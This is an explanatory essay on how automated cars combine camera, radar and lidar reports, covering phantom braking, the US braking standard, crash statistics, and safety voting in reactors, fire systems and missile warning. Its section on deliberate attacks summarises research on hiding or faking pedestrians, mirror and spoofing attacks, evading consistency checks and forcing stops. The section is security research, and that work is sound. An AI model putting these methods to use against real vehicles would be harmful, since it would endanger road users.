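Tesla's 2021 switch from radar and camera to cameras alone comes close to a natural experiment, because the cars otherwise stayed much the same. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with the transition". Complaints began to rise in November 2021, a few months after the change.

This counts against the idea that removing a radar automatically reduces needless braking. But it is weak evidence that the radar had been preventing such braking, because Tesla replaced the software at the same time. The new software might have braked for shadows even with a radar, for example if it no longer required the two sensors to agree.

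The later figures are more favourable to Tesla. It released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The cars had not regained their radars, so better software is a likely reason for much of the decline. Some owners may also have got used to the braking and stopped reporting it.

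None of this shows whether the software missed real obstacles more or less often. Software can produce fewer false alarms simply by requiring more evidence before it brakes, which can also make it miss more obstacles. Complaints about phantom braking would rarely reveal those misses, because a driver who has to brake when the software fails to has little reason to file one.

### The false-alarm tests in the US braking standard

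In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles and sets minimum performance for it. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year (Federal Register, 2024). Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

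The standard limits both kinds of error, but it tests misses far more thoroughly than false alarms. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from a maker of test equipment, lists several scenarios with vehicles and pedestrians and only two for false activation:

1. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay across a trench.
2. The car drives between two vehicles standing on either side of its path.

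The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 m/s², to any braking by the driver. Slowing by 10 mph over three seconds would stay below this limit, while slowing by 20 mph in that time would exceed it.

Both tests seem designed mainly to expose the weaknesses of radar. A flat metal plate can return a strong echo, and a radar with poor angular resolution may place the echoes of two parked cars in the lane between them. Neither test reproduces the shadows that many Tesla drivers described, so a camera-only car could pass both and still brake needlessly for a shadow on a motorway.

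A few runs on a track also cannot measure a low false-alarm rate. Twenty crossings of the plate without braking would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car brakes for such plates less than about 14% of the time. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data about braking events as an alternative to these tests, but did not adopt the idea. Such records would probably have been more informative, because they would cover the roads where the false alarms occur.

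Carmakers objected that the standard would make needless braking more common (Boigon, 2024, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say*). The objection is reasonable at high speeds. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² can wait until it is 14 metres from an obstacle, but at 100 km/h it has to start braking 55 metres away, two seconds before it would hit. A driver who is about to change lanes may not have started to steer by then. The system therefore has to brake in situations that the driver would have resolved, the kind of intervention Tesla had tried to avoid in 2016.

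FMVSS 127 does not prescribe which sensors a car must have, so a camera-only car that passes the tests is legal. However, NHTSA's cost estimate implies that it expected most carmakers to meet the standard with two sensors. The estimate includes adding radar as a second sensor to the 5% of new vehicles that NHTSA expected to lack the necessary hardware. NHTSA put the annual cost at about $72 million for these radars and $282 million for better software in all vehicles. Per vehicle, the radar costs about five times as much as the software.

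The standard also requires the car to tell the driver about a malfunction that prevents the system from meeting the minimum performance. That would address the lack of a warning in Tesla's 2016 design, at least where a blocked sensor legally counts as a malfunction.

### Where the standard stands in late 2026

Large carmakers still have to comply by September 2029, but that date may change. A correction published in November 2024, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and fixed an error in a pedestrian test, but rejected carmakers' other requests. Carmakers also challenged the standard in court. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the case was on hold in spring 2026 while the government prepared changes.

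On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the compliance deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The headline of its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the public has 60 days to comment and the old dates apply until the agency adopts the change.

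NHTSA's reason for the delay is that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Emergency braking has been on the road for two decades, but NHTSA is still collecting the data it would need to compare misses with false activations.

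### The argument for cameras alone

Musk argued against additional sensors in a post on X in August 2025. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked. "This sensor ambiguity causes increased, not decreased, risk." He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

The strongest version of this argument is that a second sensor helps only if the car has a good rule for handling disagreements, and that a bad rule can make two sensors worse than one. In the running example, the camera alone was better than both AND and OR for a middle range of cost ratios. A second sensor also adds problems, such as clocks that drift apart and detections that the software fails to match.

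Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave examples of radar causing errors in the combined system at a computer-vision conference in June 2021. In one, the system slowed down for a bridge because the radar detected a stationary object but couldn't measure its height. In another, the radar repeatedly lost and regained a car that was braking hard, which disturbed the combined estimate of its speed. Karpathy argued that the cameras had become so good that the radar added mostly noise, and that engineers would do better to spend their time improving the cameras.

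The fusion network that did worse than a lidar-only detector in simulated snow supports the general point, but in that case the camera made the results worse. Openpilot crashed into a cyclist in simulation because its rule let the camera overrule the radar. Always trusting the camera is also a rule for resolving disagreements between sensors, and it fails when the camera is wrong.

In principle, the answer to Musk's question is to weigh each report by how likely it is under the present conditions, as the Chair-Varshney rule does with likelihood ratios. If the radar's report is uninformative, its weight is zero, and the car does as well as it would with the camera alone. An additional sensor therefore cannot increase the expected loss under the best possible rule. In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly, and a radar with the wrong weight can make the car's decisions worse.

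Removing the radar also removes a way to detect camera errors. If low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, a car with a working lidar may at least detect that the two sensors disagree and slow down. In a camera-only car, the software has to determine from the images alone that visibility is too poor. Comparing several cameras with overlapping views can reveal errors, but glare or fog may affect them all.

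Musk also claimed that sensor disagreement was why Waymo's robotaxis could not drive on highways, but Waymo was already testing its cars on freeways with employees on board. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, with cars that still used radar and lidar.

### Waymo's overlapping sensors and Mobileye's product

The sixth generation of Waymo's system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views around the car. Waymo argues that these sensors have different weaknesses, so one can compensate when darkness, glare or bad weather degrades another. This argument concerns missed detections, and it depends on software being able to determine which sensor deserves more weight, which Musk doubts it can do.

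Mobileye proposes one subsystem that drives with cameras and another that drives with radar and lidar. It argues for this design by multiplying the two subsystems' probabilities of missing a danger. For example, if each misses one danger in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss only one danger in 100 million.

That product is the miss rate under an OR rule, which nearly adds the false-alarm rates. An AND rule would multiply the false-alarm rates but nearly add the miss rates, so Mobileye can't multiply both by combining two yes-or-no votes.

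It therefore needs another way to deal with the false alarms. It could add a third subsystem, as in Mobileye's own Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme. It could also make each subsystem's false alarms so rare that their sum is acceptable, but this is hard because an empty road offers far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses. Braking only mildly when a single subsystem reports an obstacle would reduce the harm of each false alarm.

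Mobileye also sells SuperVision, a mainly camera-based system for drivers who keep their eyes on the road, and adds the second subsystem for cars that let the driver look away. On this view, the number of sensors depends on who corrects the system's misses. An attentive driver already acts as a second channel. The driver's eyes fail in some of the same conditions as a camera, but the driver understands the scene far better.

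### Crashes in both kinds of fleet

Investigations have found weaknesses in both approaches. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the company's Full Self-Driving system was in use. One crash killed a pedestrian. Cameras perform badly in these conditions, and lidar or radar might have helped in some of them. But four crashes are too few to establish how much, particularly since fog and dust also affect lidar, and pedestrians reflect radar only weakly.

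Waymo's cars have hit obstacles despite their additional sensors. In June 2024, the company recalled 672 cars after one struck a utility pole in Phoenix at low speed. The software had assigned the pole a low damage score, and more sensors can't prevent a crash if the software processing their data treats a detected object as harmless. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because, with an earlier software version, they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

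Waymo's and Tesla's crash statistics measure different things. Over 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025, Waymo counted 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would have expected from human drivers in the same areas. Tesla reported one crash per 6.4 million miles with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per million miles in its cars with it off.

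Supervision alone is enough to make these figures incomparable. A Tesla under supervision normally crashes only if the software makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it. Suppose the software alone would cause a crash every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99 out of 100 of those crashes. The supervised car would then crash once every 5 million miles. To match that record, a driverless car would need software that causes crashes one-hundredth as often.

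Drivers also use Autopilot largely on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities, while Waymo has done most of its driving on city streets in a few areas it has mapped in detail. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas Waymo's figure covers injuries. The companies also use different software, and Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice. Even a fair comparison of crash rates would show only which complete system was safer, not how much of the difference was due to the sensors.

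Comparing the same cars before and after a change avoids some of these problems, but it requires reliable mileage data. In its 2017 report on the Florida crash, NHTSA calculated that crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The rates covered all driving, including miles with Autosteer switched off. Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) traced the improvement to missing mileage data. For the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation.

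Carmakers could isolate a sensor's effect much more directly by recording camera, radar and lidar data on the same drives, having people label the real dangers, and running the software with and without each sensor. If they trained each version properly for the sensors it had, any difference in misses and false alarms would not be due to the roads or the driver. Testing several combining rules on the same recordings would separate the value of the radar from the quality of the rule that uses it.

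## Deliberate attacks on one or more sensors

In the running example, a camera report of danger multiplies the odds of danger by a likelihood ratio of 196. On a street where someone has put up a picture that the camera's network classifies as a person, the camera reports danger whether or not anyone is present, so the ratio is about 1. Attackers choose the place, the weather and the sensor, so error rates averaged over ordinary driving don't describe what they can achieve.

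An attacker may want to cause a miss by hiding a real object, so that the car drives into it, or a false alarm by faking an object, so that the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily.

### How many channels an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker controls what some of the *n* channels report, and the rest are correct. Under a *k*-out-of-*n* rule, the attacker must compromise at least *n* − *k* + 1 channels to hide an object, so that at most *k* − 1 report it. Inventing an object on an empty road requires false reports from at least *k* channels.

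| Rule | Channels needed to hide | Channels needed to invent |
|---|---|---|
| AND, two channels | 1 | 2 |
| OR, two channels | 2 | 1 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-out-of-4 | 2 | 3 |
| *k*-out-of-*n* | *n* − *k* + 1 | *k* |

An AND pair resists invented objects, but an attacker can hide a pedestrian by blinding one sensor. An OR pair has the opposite weakness, since spoofing one sensor is enough to invent an object. With four channels, raising the requirement from two votes to three means an attacker must compromise one more channel to invent an object and one fewer to hide a real one. To withstand either attack when *t* channels are compromised, a car needs 2*t* + 1 channels and a majority vote, which means three channels for one compromise and five for two.

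Each count is one more than the number of stuck channels that the same vote tolerates. However, an attacker can deliberately cause two failures in the same minute, which random faults are very unlikely to do.

An attacker may also need to defeat fewer channels than the table gives, because the channels that were not attacked can still make mistakes. In the earlier example, the radar misses 60% of pedestrians who are standing still, and the lidar misses 3% of dangers. If an attacker defeats only the camera when such a pedestrian is present, a two-out-of-three vote detects the pedestrian only if both the radar and the lidar do. The vote then fails in 1 − 0.4 × 0.97, or 61%, of cases.

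### Hiding a pedestrian from camera and lidar

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, tested whether a pedestrian could be hidden from detectors, using the nuScenes recordings of city driving. They inserted a computer-generated pedestrian 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car at 50 recorded moments, turned it to four angles and simulated its lidar returns. One detector used only the camera, and the other was a network that fuses camera and lidar data. A program adapted the pedestrian's appearance and shape to fool one detector or both. The last column of the table below follows from the other three.

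| Pedestrian adapted to fool | Camera detector misses | Fusion network misses | Both miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 5% | 20% | 1% | 24% |
| the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% | 81% |
| the fusion network | 15% | 87% | 14% | 88% |
| both | 68% | 96% | 64% | 100% |

An OR rule would miss the pedestrian only when both detectors did, so an attack aimed at one detector would succeed in 14% to 20% of trials instead of 78% to 87%. With an AND rule, the same attacks would succeed slightly more often than against the targeted detector alone. If the pedestrian were adapted to fool both detectors, the OR rule would fail in about two-thirds of trials and the AND rule in nearly all.

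Both detectors use the camera, so they are not separate channels. The experiment included no detector that used lidar alone, so it can't show how often independent camera and lidar channels would fail together. The fusion network also missed a fifth of the unadapted pedestrians, so the attack doesn't account for all of its 96% miss rate.

A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, so it should already be braking at most of the tested distances. The results therefore apply mainly to slow traffic.

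A car also records more than one frame of a pedestrian. If the 64% chance of fooling the detectors applied independently to each of 20 frames, the pedestrian would stay hidden in all of them about once in 7,500 attempts. If a pedestrian who fools the detectors once fools them every time, the chance stays at 64%. Li and colleagues did not follow the pedestrian through successive frames, so the chance of staying hidden throughout could be anywhere between these two figures.

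Keeping the software secret would probably not help much. The program had access only to the detectors' outputs, and the finished pedestrians also evaded detectors it had never used. A second fusion network missed them in 98.7% of trials, and a different camera detector missed them in 57.6%.

### Inventing a pedestrian

An attack can also aim to make the system detect an object that isn't there. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

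This is weak evidence about fusion because it is a single case without a success rate, and it assumes that an attacker could produce both signals in perfect alignment. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere they list it among the algorithms that process lidar points. If they ran it on lidar points only, the picture played no part in fooling it.

### Attacks on camera and radar

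*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests five networks on nuScenes recordings with one sensor's data altered at a time. Two of the networks, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The table gives the share of mean average precision each of these two lost.

| Altered data | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, mildest motion blur tested | 20% | 14% |
| Camera, strongest motion blur tested | 25% | 25% |
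| Radar, 70% of points removed | 3% | 3% |
| Radar, 50% extra false points | 2% | 7% |

The small losses in the last two rows have the same cause as the large ones above them. Detectors of this kind commonly find objects with the camera first and then keep only the radar data that match, so false radar points do little harm. This also means that correct radar data help little when the camera fails, which is why intact radar data could not make up for the blur in the camera attacks. An attacker who wants to hide an object from such a network needs to attack only the camera, just as defeating one sensor is enough under an AND rule.

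The camera losses level off at 25% for both networks. Since the study altered only the front camera's images, the average may include objects that other cameras captured clearly, in which case the loss directly ahead was larger. The study also measured average accuracy and did not try to hide or invent a particular object, so a targeted attack on the radar might do more damage than the study found.

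### The attacks of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues challenged the idea that one object cannot fool two kinds of sensor. They altered an object's shape so that both camera and lidar processing missed it. According to Tian and colleagues, the driving system failed to detect such objects and crashed. Khan and colleagues say the tests used simulation with Baidu's Apollo software and recorded data, along with some physical testing.

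Li and colleagues report that this attack succeeded 18.6% of the time against their camera detector, 44.2% against the fusion network and 20.9% against both. These numbers can't all be right, because an attack can't fool both detectors more often than it fools the camera detector. Li and colleagues also warn that the older attacks assume different knowledge and are not directly comparable with theirs.

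In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues attacked camera-lidar fusion through the lidar alone, placing false lidar points that were consistent with the camera image. This works because a camera measures an object's direction well but its distance only indirectly, so a false distance need not contradict the image. Li and colleagues list a success rate of 87.3% for the attack against a fusion network, with the same warning about comparisons.

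The table of counts does not cover this attack because it assumes an empty road. If the camera has detected a real car and the software matches it with a false lidar object in the same direction, the camera's detection counts as one of the two votes. An attacker can then create a false, nearer obstacle under an AND rule by compromising only one channel. Whether this works depends on how strictly the software compares distances when it matches detections.

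### Tests with moving vehicles

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (*Seeing is Deceiving*, 2025) used ordinary mirrors to attack the lidar of a real test car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The mirrors hid a traffic cone in some tests and created phantom obstacles in others. The false data passed through the whole driving system and triggered emergency braking.

The mirrors cost about $60, so the tests weaken a claim in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), a paper on camera attacks. The paper says that altering lidar data typically requires complex equipment such as lasers or industrial 3D printers, while printed patterns that fool a camera are cheaper. The mirrors also get around defences that reject foreign laser pulses, because they reflect the car's own.

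*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports another attack on real vehicles, which caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, greater than the width of a typical lane, in three lidar-based positioning algorithms. The attack did not target object detection, but an error like this could bypass a vote. If it corrupted the lane estimate that all three channels share in BMW's example, the attacker could hide a stopped car with one compromise, whatever the value of *k*.

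Both of these vehicle tests targeted lidar-based functions, whereas the high success rates against fused detection come from attacks inserted digitally into recordings. Attacks on fused perception and real-world tests are also in the minority across the wider literature. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues survey, seven attack fused perception and 15 include real-world tests. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in a separate *SoK* and found that only four of 59 attacks on detection or positioning had been evaluated against sensor fusion.

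Results from recordings may not hold on the road. Some of the safety violations that Tian and colleagues found in simulation did not recur in a real car, even though they came from accidental faults, which need no aiming. An attack also has to keep working as the car moves. Zhang and colleagues point out that a false lidar object closer than 5 metres is hard to create against modern sensors, because a nearby object should return many points. A false object farther away can still cause hard braking if it appears to be moving into the car's path, but the attacker has to sustain the deception over many frames.

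### Whether another sensor adds security

Khan and colleagues say it is false to assume that redundancy alone makes fusion secure. They found that researchers who defeat a single sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. Zhang and colleagues are more favourable to fusion, citing benchmarks in which it made single-sensor attacks less effective. In their example, the camera still detects an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data.

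That example holds only if the camera's report is enough to make the car act. Under an AND rule, removing the object from the lidar data hides it from the car. To hide an object from a car with only a camera, an attacker must defeat the camera, but if the car requires camera and lidar to agree, the attacker can defeat whichever is easier. The second sensor does make inventing an object harder, so whether it adds security depends on the rule and the attacker's goal.

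More sensors of the same type add much less protection than sensors of different types. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, write that redundancy helps against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows and targets a particular sensor. Suppose a car uses majority voting among a camera, a radar and a lidar. Its designers add a second camera but still require two votes to brake. One picture that fools both cameras now makes the car brake, which it could not do with only one camera. If the designers require three votes, a light that dazzles both cameras hides a pedestrian. The two cameras should share one vote, since one attack can defeat both.

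### Checking for impossible readings

A solid object blocks laser pulses from reaching the road behind it. If a lidar reports a car but also detects the road through it, the car is probably not real. Zhang and colleagues describe defences that look for such contradictions and for objects that jump between frames, move in physically implausible ways or don't fit the scene. Many of these checks need only one sensor.

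Other checks compare sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests dividing the difference between two distance measurements by their combined uncertainty:

*e* = |*d*_camera − *d*_radar| / (*σ*_camera + *σ*_radar).

Suppose the camera measures 42 metres with an uncertainty of 2 metres, and the radar measures 40 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres. Then *e* is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the measurements are compatible. If the radar measured 20 metres instead, *e* would be 22/2.5 = 8.8. With an alarm limit of 1, this test is equivalent to checking whether two of Marzullo's intervals overlap.

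An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, in this case by shifting one measurement by less than 2.5 metres. Blurring the camera image could also help the attacker, because higher uncertainty makes *e* smaller. The check can't reveal a pedestrian whom both sensors miss.

The paper proposes deciding which sensor is wrong when *e* is large by predicting the present scene from earlier frames and trusting the sensor that fits the prediction better. The paper does not test this method, which would be least useful when a pedestrian has just stepped into view.

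### False alarms and forced stops

Sensors often disagree even when no one is attacking them. In the nuScenes recordings that Cao, Jaber and colleagues analysed, one detector, camera or lidar, found an object that the other missed for 31% of all labelled objects. Within 10 metres of the car, the figure was still 24%.

In the running example, the camera and the radar disagree in about 14,900 of a million situations. If ten of the million were attacks, a check that flagged every disagreement and caught all ten would be right in about one alarm in 1,500. A higher alarm limit reduces false alarms but lets an attacker alter the readings more without being detected. Tsai and colleagues face the same problem with a monitor that compares a vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal driving and switches to a backup when the difference is too large. They warn that an inaccurate model can cause many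 false alarms or many missed attacks.

If a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, every voting rule becomes OR. The car keeps driving only if all channels report a clear road, so an attacker can stop it through just one channel. This is a **denial-of-service attack**, which makes a system unusable without taking control of it. Under this policy, a two-out-of-three vote no longer protects against invented objects.

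Excluding a suspicious sensor for the rest of the journey lets an attacker disable the camera first and the lidar later, without ever having to deceive both at once. The attacker might also get the wrong sensor excluded, as happened by accident on the Airbus A321.

If a car slows down instead of stopping when its sensors disagree, an attacker who deceives one sensor can delay it but cannot bring it to a halt. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the car's braking distance from 14 metres to 5, and the traffic behind it has less to react to than if it stopped.

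An attacker can force a stop without causing a false sensor reading. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wan and colleagues, who found that objects in certain places made planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily. The sensors correctly detect the object and agree with one another, so neither a different voting rule nor a consistency check would prevent the stop. The planning software has to recognise that the object is not in the way.

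## How engineers choose a rule

No voting rule is best against every error, fault and attack, so engineers have to decide which of these matter most for the machine they are building. Six questions, taken in order, settle most of the choice:

1. **Is there a safe state?** If so, a false alarm costs only time and money, and one channel's report can be enough to stop the machine. Otherwise, a needless stop is a danger too.
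2. **What does each error cost, and how often does the danger occur?** The answers determine the break-even points between the rules.
3. **Which errors do the sensors share?** If rain makes both sensors miss pedestrians, the designer needs a different sensor or a machine that doesn't operate in rain.
4. **Which faults must the machine survive?** The number of channels that may be stuck at "clear" or at "danger" determines how many channels the machine needs and how many votes it requires.
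5. **How much delay is affordable?** Waiting for a second report prevents false alarms, but the danger may be getting closer.
6. **What can the engineers demonstrate?** A rule may look best on paper only because of an assumption that nobody can test.

The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. Werling and colleagues give the example of a tree falling just in front of an automated car in a traffic jam. They estimate that this happens about six times in a billion hours of driving and causes severe injury in a tenth of cases. They accept this risk, so the car needs no rule for falling trees. In another example, they assume the sensors can't make automatic lane changes safe enough, so they remove the feature.

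An automated car needs to respond to a car stopped partly in its lane. In the engineers' example, it meets one every 50 hours and would kill someone in a tenth of these encounters if it did nothing, which is one death every 500 hours. The engineers allow one death per billion hours, so the car can fail in at most 1 in 2 million encounters. They used a vote to meet this limit.

The answer to the last question can force the designers to start over. Weast wants at most one safety-relevant sensing failure per 10 million hours, and proposes to show that each of two subsystems fails at most once in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars could show this in a few months. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the target rate. But a correlation of only 0.0009 between their hourly failures would raise that chance to the target limit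 of 1 in 10 million, and showing that the correlation is lower would take about as much driving as testing the whole system.

Different machines give very different answers to these questions.

| Machine | Harm from a needless action | Harm from a miss | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | lost power, strain on the plant | damage to the core | 2-out-of-4 |
| Gas fire extinguisher | lost gas, danger to people in the room | the fire spreads | two detectors, then a delay |
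| Missile warning | possibly a nuclear war | less time to respond | two kinds of sensor, then human judgement |
| Car | rear-end collision | collision with whatever is ahead | no standard rule |

### Reactors and the fourth channel

Reactors commonly require two votes out of four because of maintenance, even though they have a safe state, which seems to favour OR. A reactor can reach that state by dropping its control rods into the core to shut down.

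The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instrumentation and Controls*, a draft review of a small reactor designed by NuScale, summarises the legal requirements. No single failure may disable the protection, and taking a channel out of service must not remove the required minimum redundancy. If a channel loses power or its connection, the system must fail into a safe state or another state the designer has shown to be acceptable.

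Suppose technicians have taken one channel out for testing. The remaining channels must still shut down the reactor when necessary if one of them is stuck at "clear", and must not shut it down needlessly if one is stuck at "danger". The smallest vote that tolerates either fault is 2-out-of-3, so the reactor needs four channels in total. NuScale's *PHYSICS TESTS Exceptions*, part of the reactor's technical specifications, gives the same reason for the fourth channel.

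Technicians can take a channel out of service by bypassing it, so that it never votes for a shutdown, or by setting it to "trip", so that it always does.

| The channel taken out | Rule for the other three | If one of them is stuck at "clear" | If one of them is stuck at "danger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bypassed | 2-out-of-3 | the reactor still shuts down when necessary | no needless shutdown |
| set to "trip" | 1-out-of-3 | the reactor still shuts down when necessary | needless shutdown |

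In 1988 the regulator required certain reactors to take the seemingly cautious option of setting the channel to "trip" if a repair took longer than 48 hours. The reactors' owners objected because some sensors sit inside the pressurised part of the plant, where nobody can repair them until the next outage, so the reactor could run on a 1-out-of-3 vote for months.

Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson (1989) presented the owners' case in *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals*. They converted both kinds of error into one unit, the risk of a core melt. A failure to shut down can lead to a core melt, and so can a needless shutdown, because it disturbs the plant and relies on other equipment to work. Using one unit meant they didn't have to choose an arbitrary weight for a false alarm.

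They found that setting the broken channel to "trip" hardly made the protection more reliable. Most of the remaining risk came from common-cause failures and circuit breaker failures, which an easier vote among the sensors doesn't prevent. The "trip" setting did make needless shutdowns more likely, partly because of human error. Whenever technicians tested another channel, they had to bypass one of the two and leave the other at "trip", and a mistake with the switches could shut down the reactor.

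Enzinna and colleagues wrote for the owners, who lose money whenever a reactor stops, but the formulas for broken sensors support their position. With the fault rates used earlier and 5% of faults sharing a common cause, a 1-out-of-3 vote fails on demand about a quarter less often than a 2-out-of-3 vote, but it causes a needless shutdown about every 39 years instead of every 2,300. NuScale allows its reactor to run with one channel bypassed until the next shutdown, which is essentially what the owners wanted.

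A system can also treat a broken channel differently during a repair. STP's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Design Verification for Safety-Related Systems* describes a design for two planned reactors in Texas in which a channel that detects a fault in itself counts as a vote to shut down, so the system errs towards safety before anyone has investigated. An operator can then bypass the faulty channel, which restores protection against a needless shutdown. The controls let the operator bypass only one channel at a time, because bypassing two would turn the vote into AND.

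The vote among sensors is the first of several in NuScale's design. Two separate divisions of electronics each count the four votes, and either can shut down the reactor on its own, which is an OR rule. Current reaches the rod drives along two parallel paths, and each path has two circuit breakers, one controlled by each division. If one division opens both its breakers, it cuts both paths and the rods drop. If a single breaker opens by mistake, the other path keeps the rods up.

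### Fire suppression

Some computer rooms have systems that put out fires by flooding the room with gas. Discharging the gas is expensive, and it can be lethal if the gas is carbon dioxide, as Security Sales & Integration's *Heed Hazards of Clean & Dry Agent Systems* (2016) warns. A discharge cannot be safely undone, but a fire usually grows slowly enough to allow a short wait.

The usual solution is a staged AND rule. According to the *Guidance Document on Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* from the FIA, a British trade association, the standards recommend that the first detector to respond starts only a first-stage alarm. A second detector starts the second stage, and the system releases the gas after a delay of up to 30 seconds. *Inspection Testing and Maintenance of Gaseous Systems* describes a similar arrangement with a delay, normally 20 seconds, during which people can still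 stop the release.

According to the insurer AXA XL, the most common way to confirm an alarm is **cross-zoning**. Designers divide the detectors into two groups, and the gas is released only if at least one detector in each group responds. This is an OR rule within each group and an AND rule between them. One broken detector cannot release the gas, and it cannot prevent the release if its group has another detector close enough to the fire.

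Suppose each of the two groups has four detectors, and each detector gives a false alarm once every ten years that lasts an hour. If any one detector could release the gas, the system would discharge needlessly about every 15 months. With cross-zoning, independent false alarms in both groups would overlap about once in 27,000 years. The real interval is much shorter, because dust from building work could easily set off both groups on the same afternoon.

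Some installations use a different type of smoke detector in each group to make shared false alarms rarer. But one common type responds faster to flaming fires and the other to smouldering ones, so under the AND rule the slower type can delay the release in a real fire. The designers can accept this delay because the first detector has already warned the people in the room.

### Missile warning

The United States seeks to confirm a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, a practice known as **dual phenomenology**. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground-based radars detect the missiles several minutes later. A glint of sunlight that causes a false satellite detection should not produce a radar echo.

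The answers to the first two questions strongly favour AND, because a nuclear response is irreversible and real attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor will produce far more false alarms than correct ones. However, waiting for the radar uses up several minutes of a flight that lasts about half an hour, and an attacker who blinded one kind of sensor could prevent confirmation. The country can tolerate these drawbacks partly because its missile submarines would probably survive a first strike and could still respond after a late warning.

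Two false alarms show why the confirmation also has to bypass shared computers. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the warning centre's live displays as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false numbers of incoming missiles into warning messages. The sensors gave no false readings in either case, but a vote among them would have been useless if the faulty computer had counted it. Officers recognised the alarms as false because they could check what the satellites and radars were detecting.

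The military also responded in stages. Fighter aircraft took off in 1979 and bomber crews started their engines in 1980, before anyone had confirmed an attack. Such steps save time if the attack is real, and commanders can reverse them if it isn't. But an opponent who sees them may think an attack is coming.

### Slowing on one report and braking on two

A car can also respond in stages, braking hard when both sensors report a danger and slowing down when only one does. The running example shows how much this helps. In a million situations, 100 of them dangerous, the reports divide as follows.

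| Reports | Real dangers | Empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.1 | 50 |
| Camera only | 4.9 | 4,950 |
| Radar only | 1.9 | 9,949 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 984,951 |

Suppose a needless slowdown does one-fiftieth as much harm as a needless emergency stop. Suppose also that when the danger is real, slowing down prevents 70% of the harm that a miss would cause, because the second sensor gets another chance to detect the pedestrian and the car is already slower if it has to brake. As before, let a miss be as bad as 3,000 false alarms. The total harm, counted in needless emergency stops, is then

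- 50 for the needless emergency stops,
- 14,899/50 = 298 for the needless slowdowns,
- 3,000 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 6.8) = 6,420 for the dangers that one or both sensors miss.

For the staged rule, the sum is 6,768, compared with 20,750 for AND, 15,249 for OR and 11,000 for the camera alone. The staged rule causes as few needless emergency stops as AND but avoids most of the harm from AND's extra misses.

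The car can also treat the two sensors differently. When only one sensor reports something, the best response depends on how many false alarms engineers would accept to avoid one miss.

| Report | Ignore it | Slow down | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | below 29 | 29 to 3,300 | above 3,300 |
| Radar only | below 150 | 150 to 17,100 | above 17,100 |

When braking hard was the only available response, the car should have started to act on the camera alone once a miss was worth 1,010 false alarms, and on the radar alone at 5,236. Both values now fall in the middle column. A designer who isn't sure whether a miss is worth 500 or 3,000 false alarms previously had to choose between two rules, but can now use one rule for the whole range.

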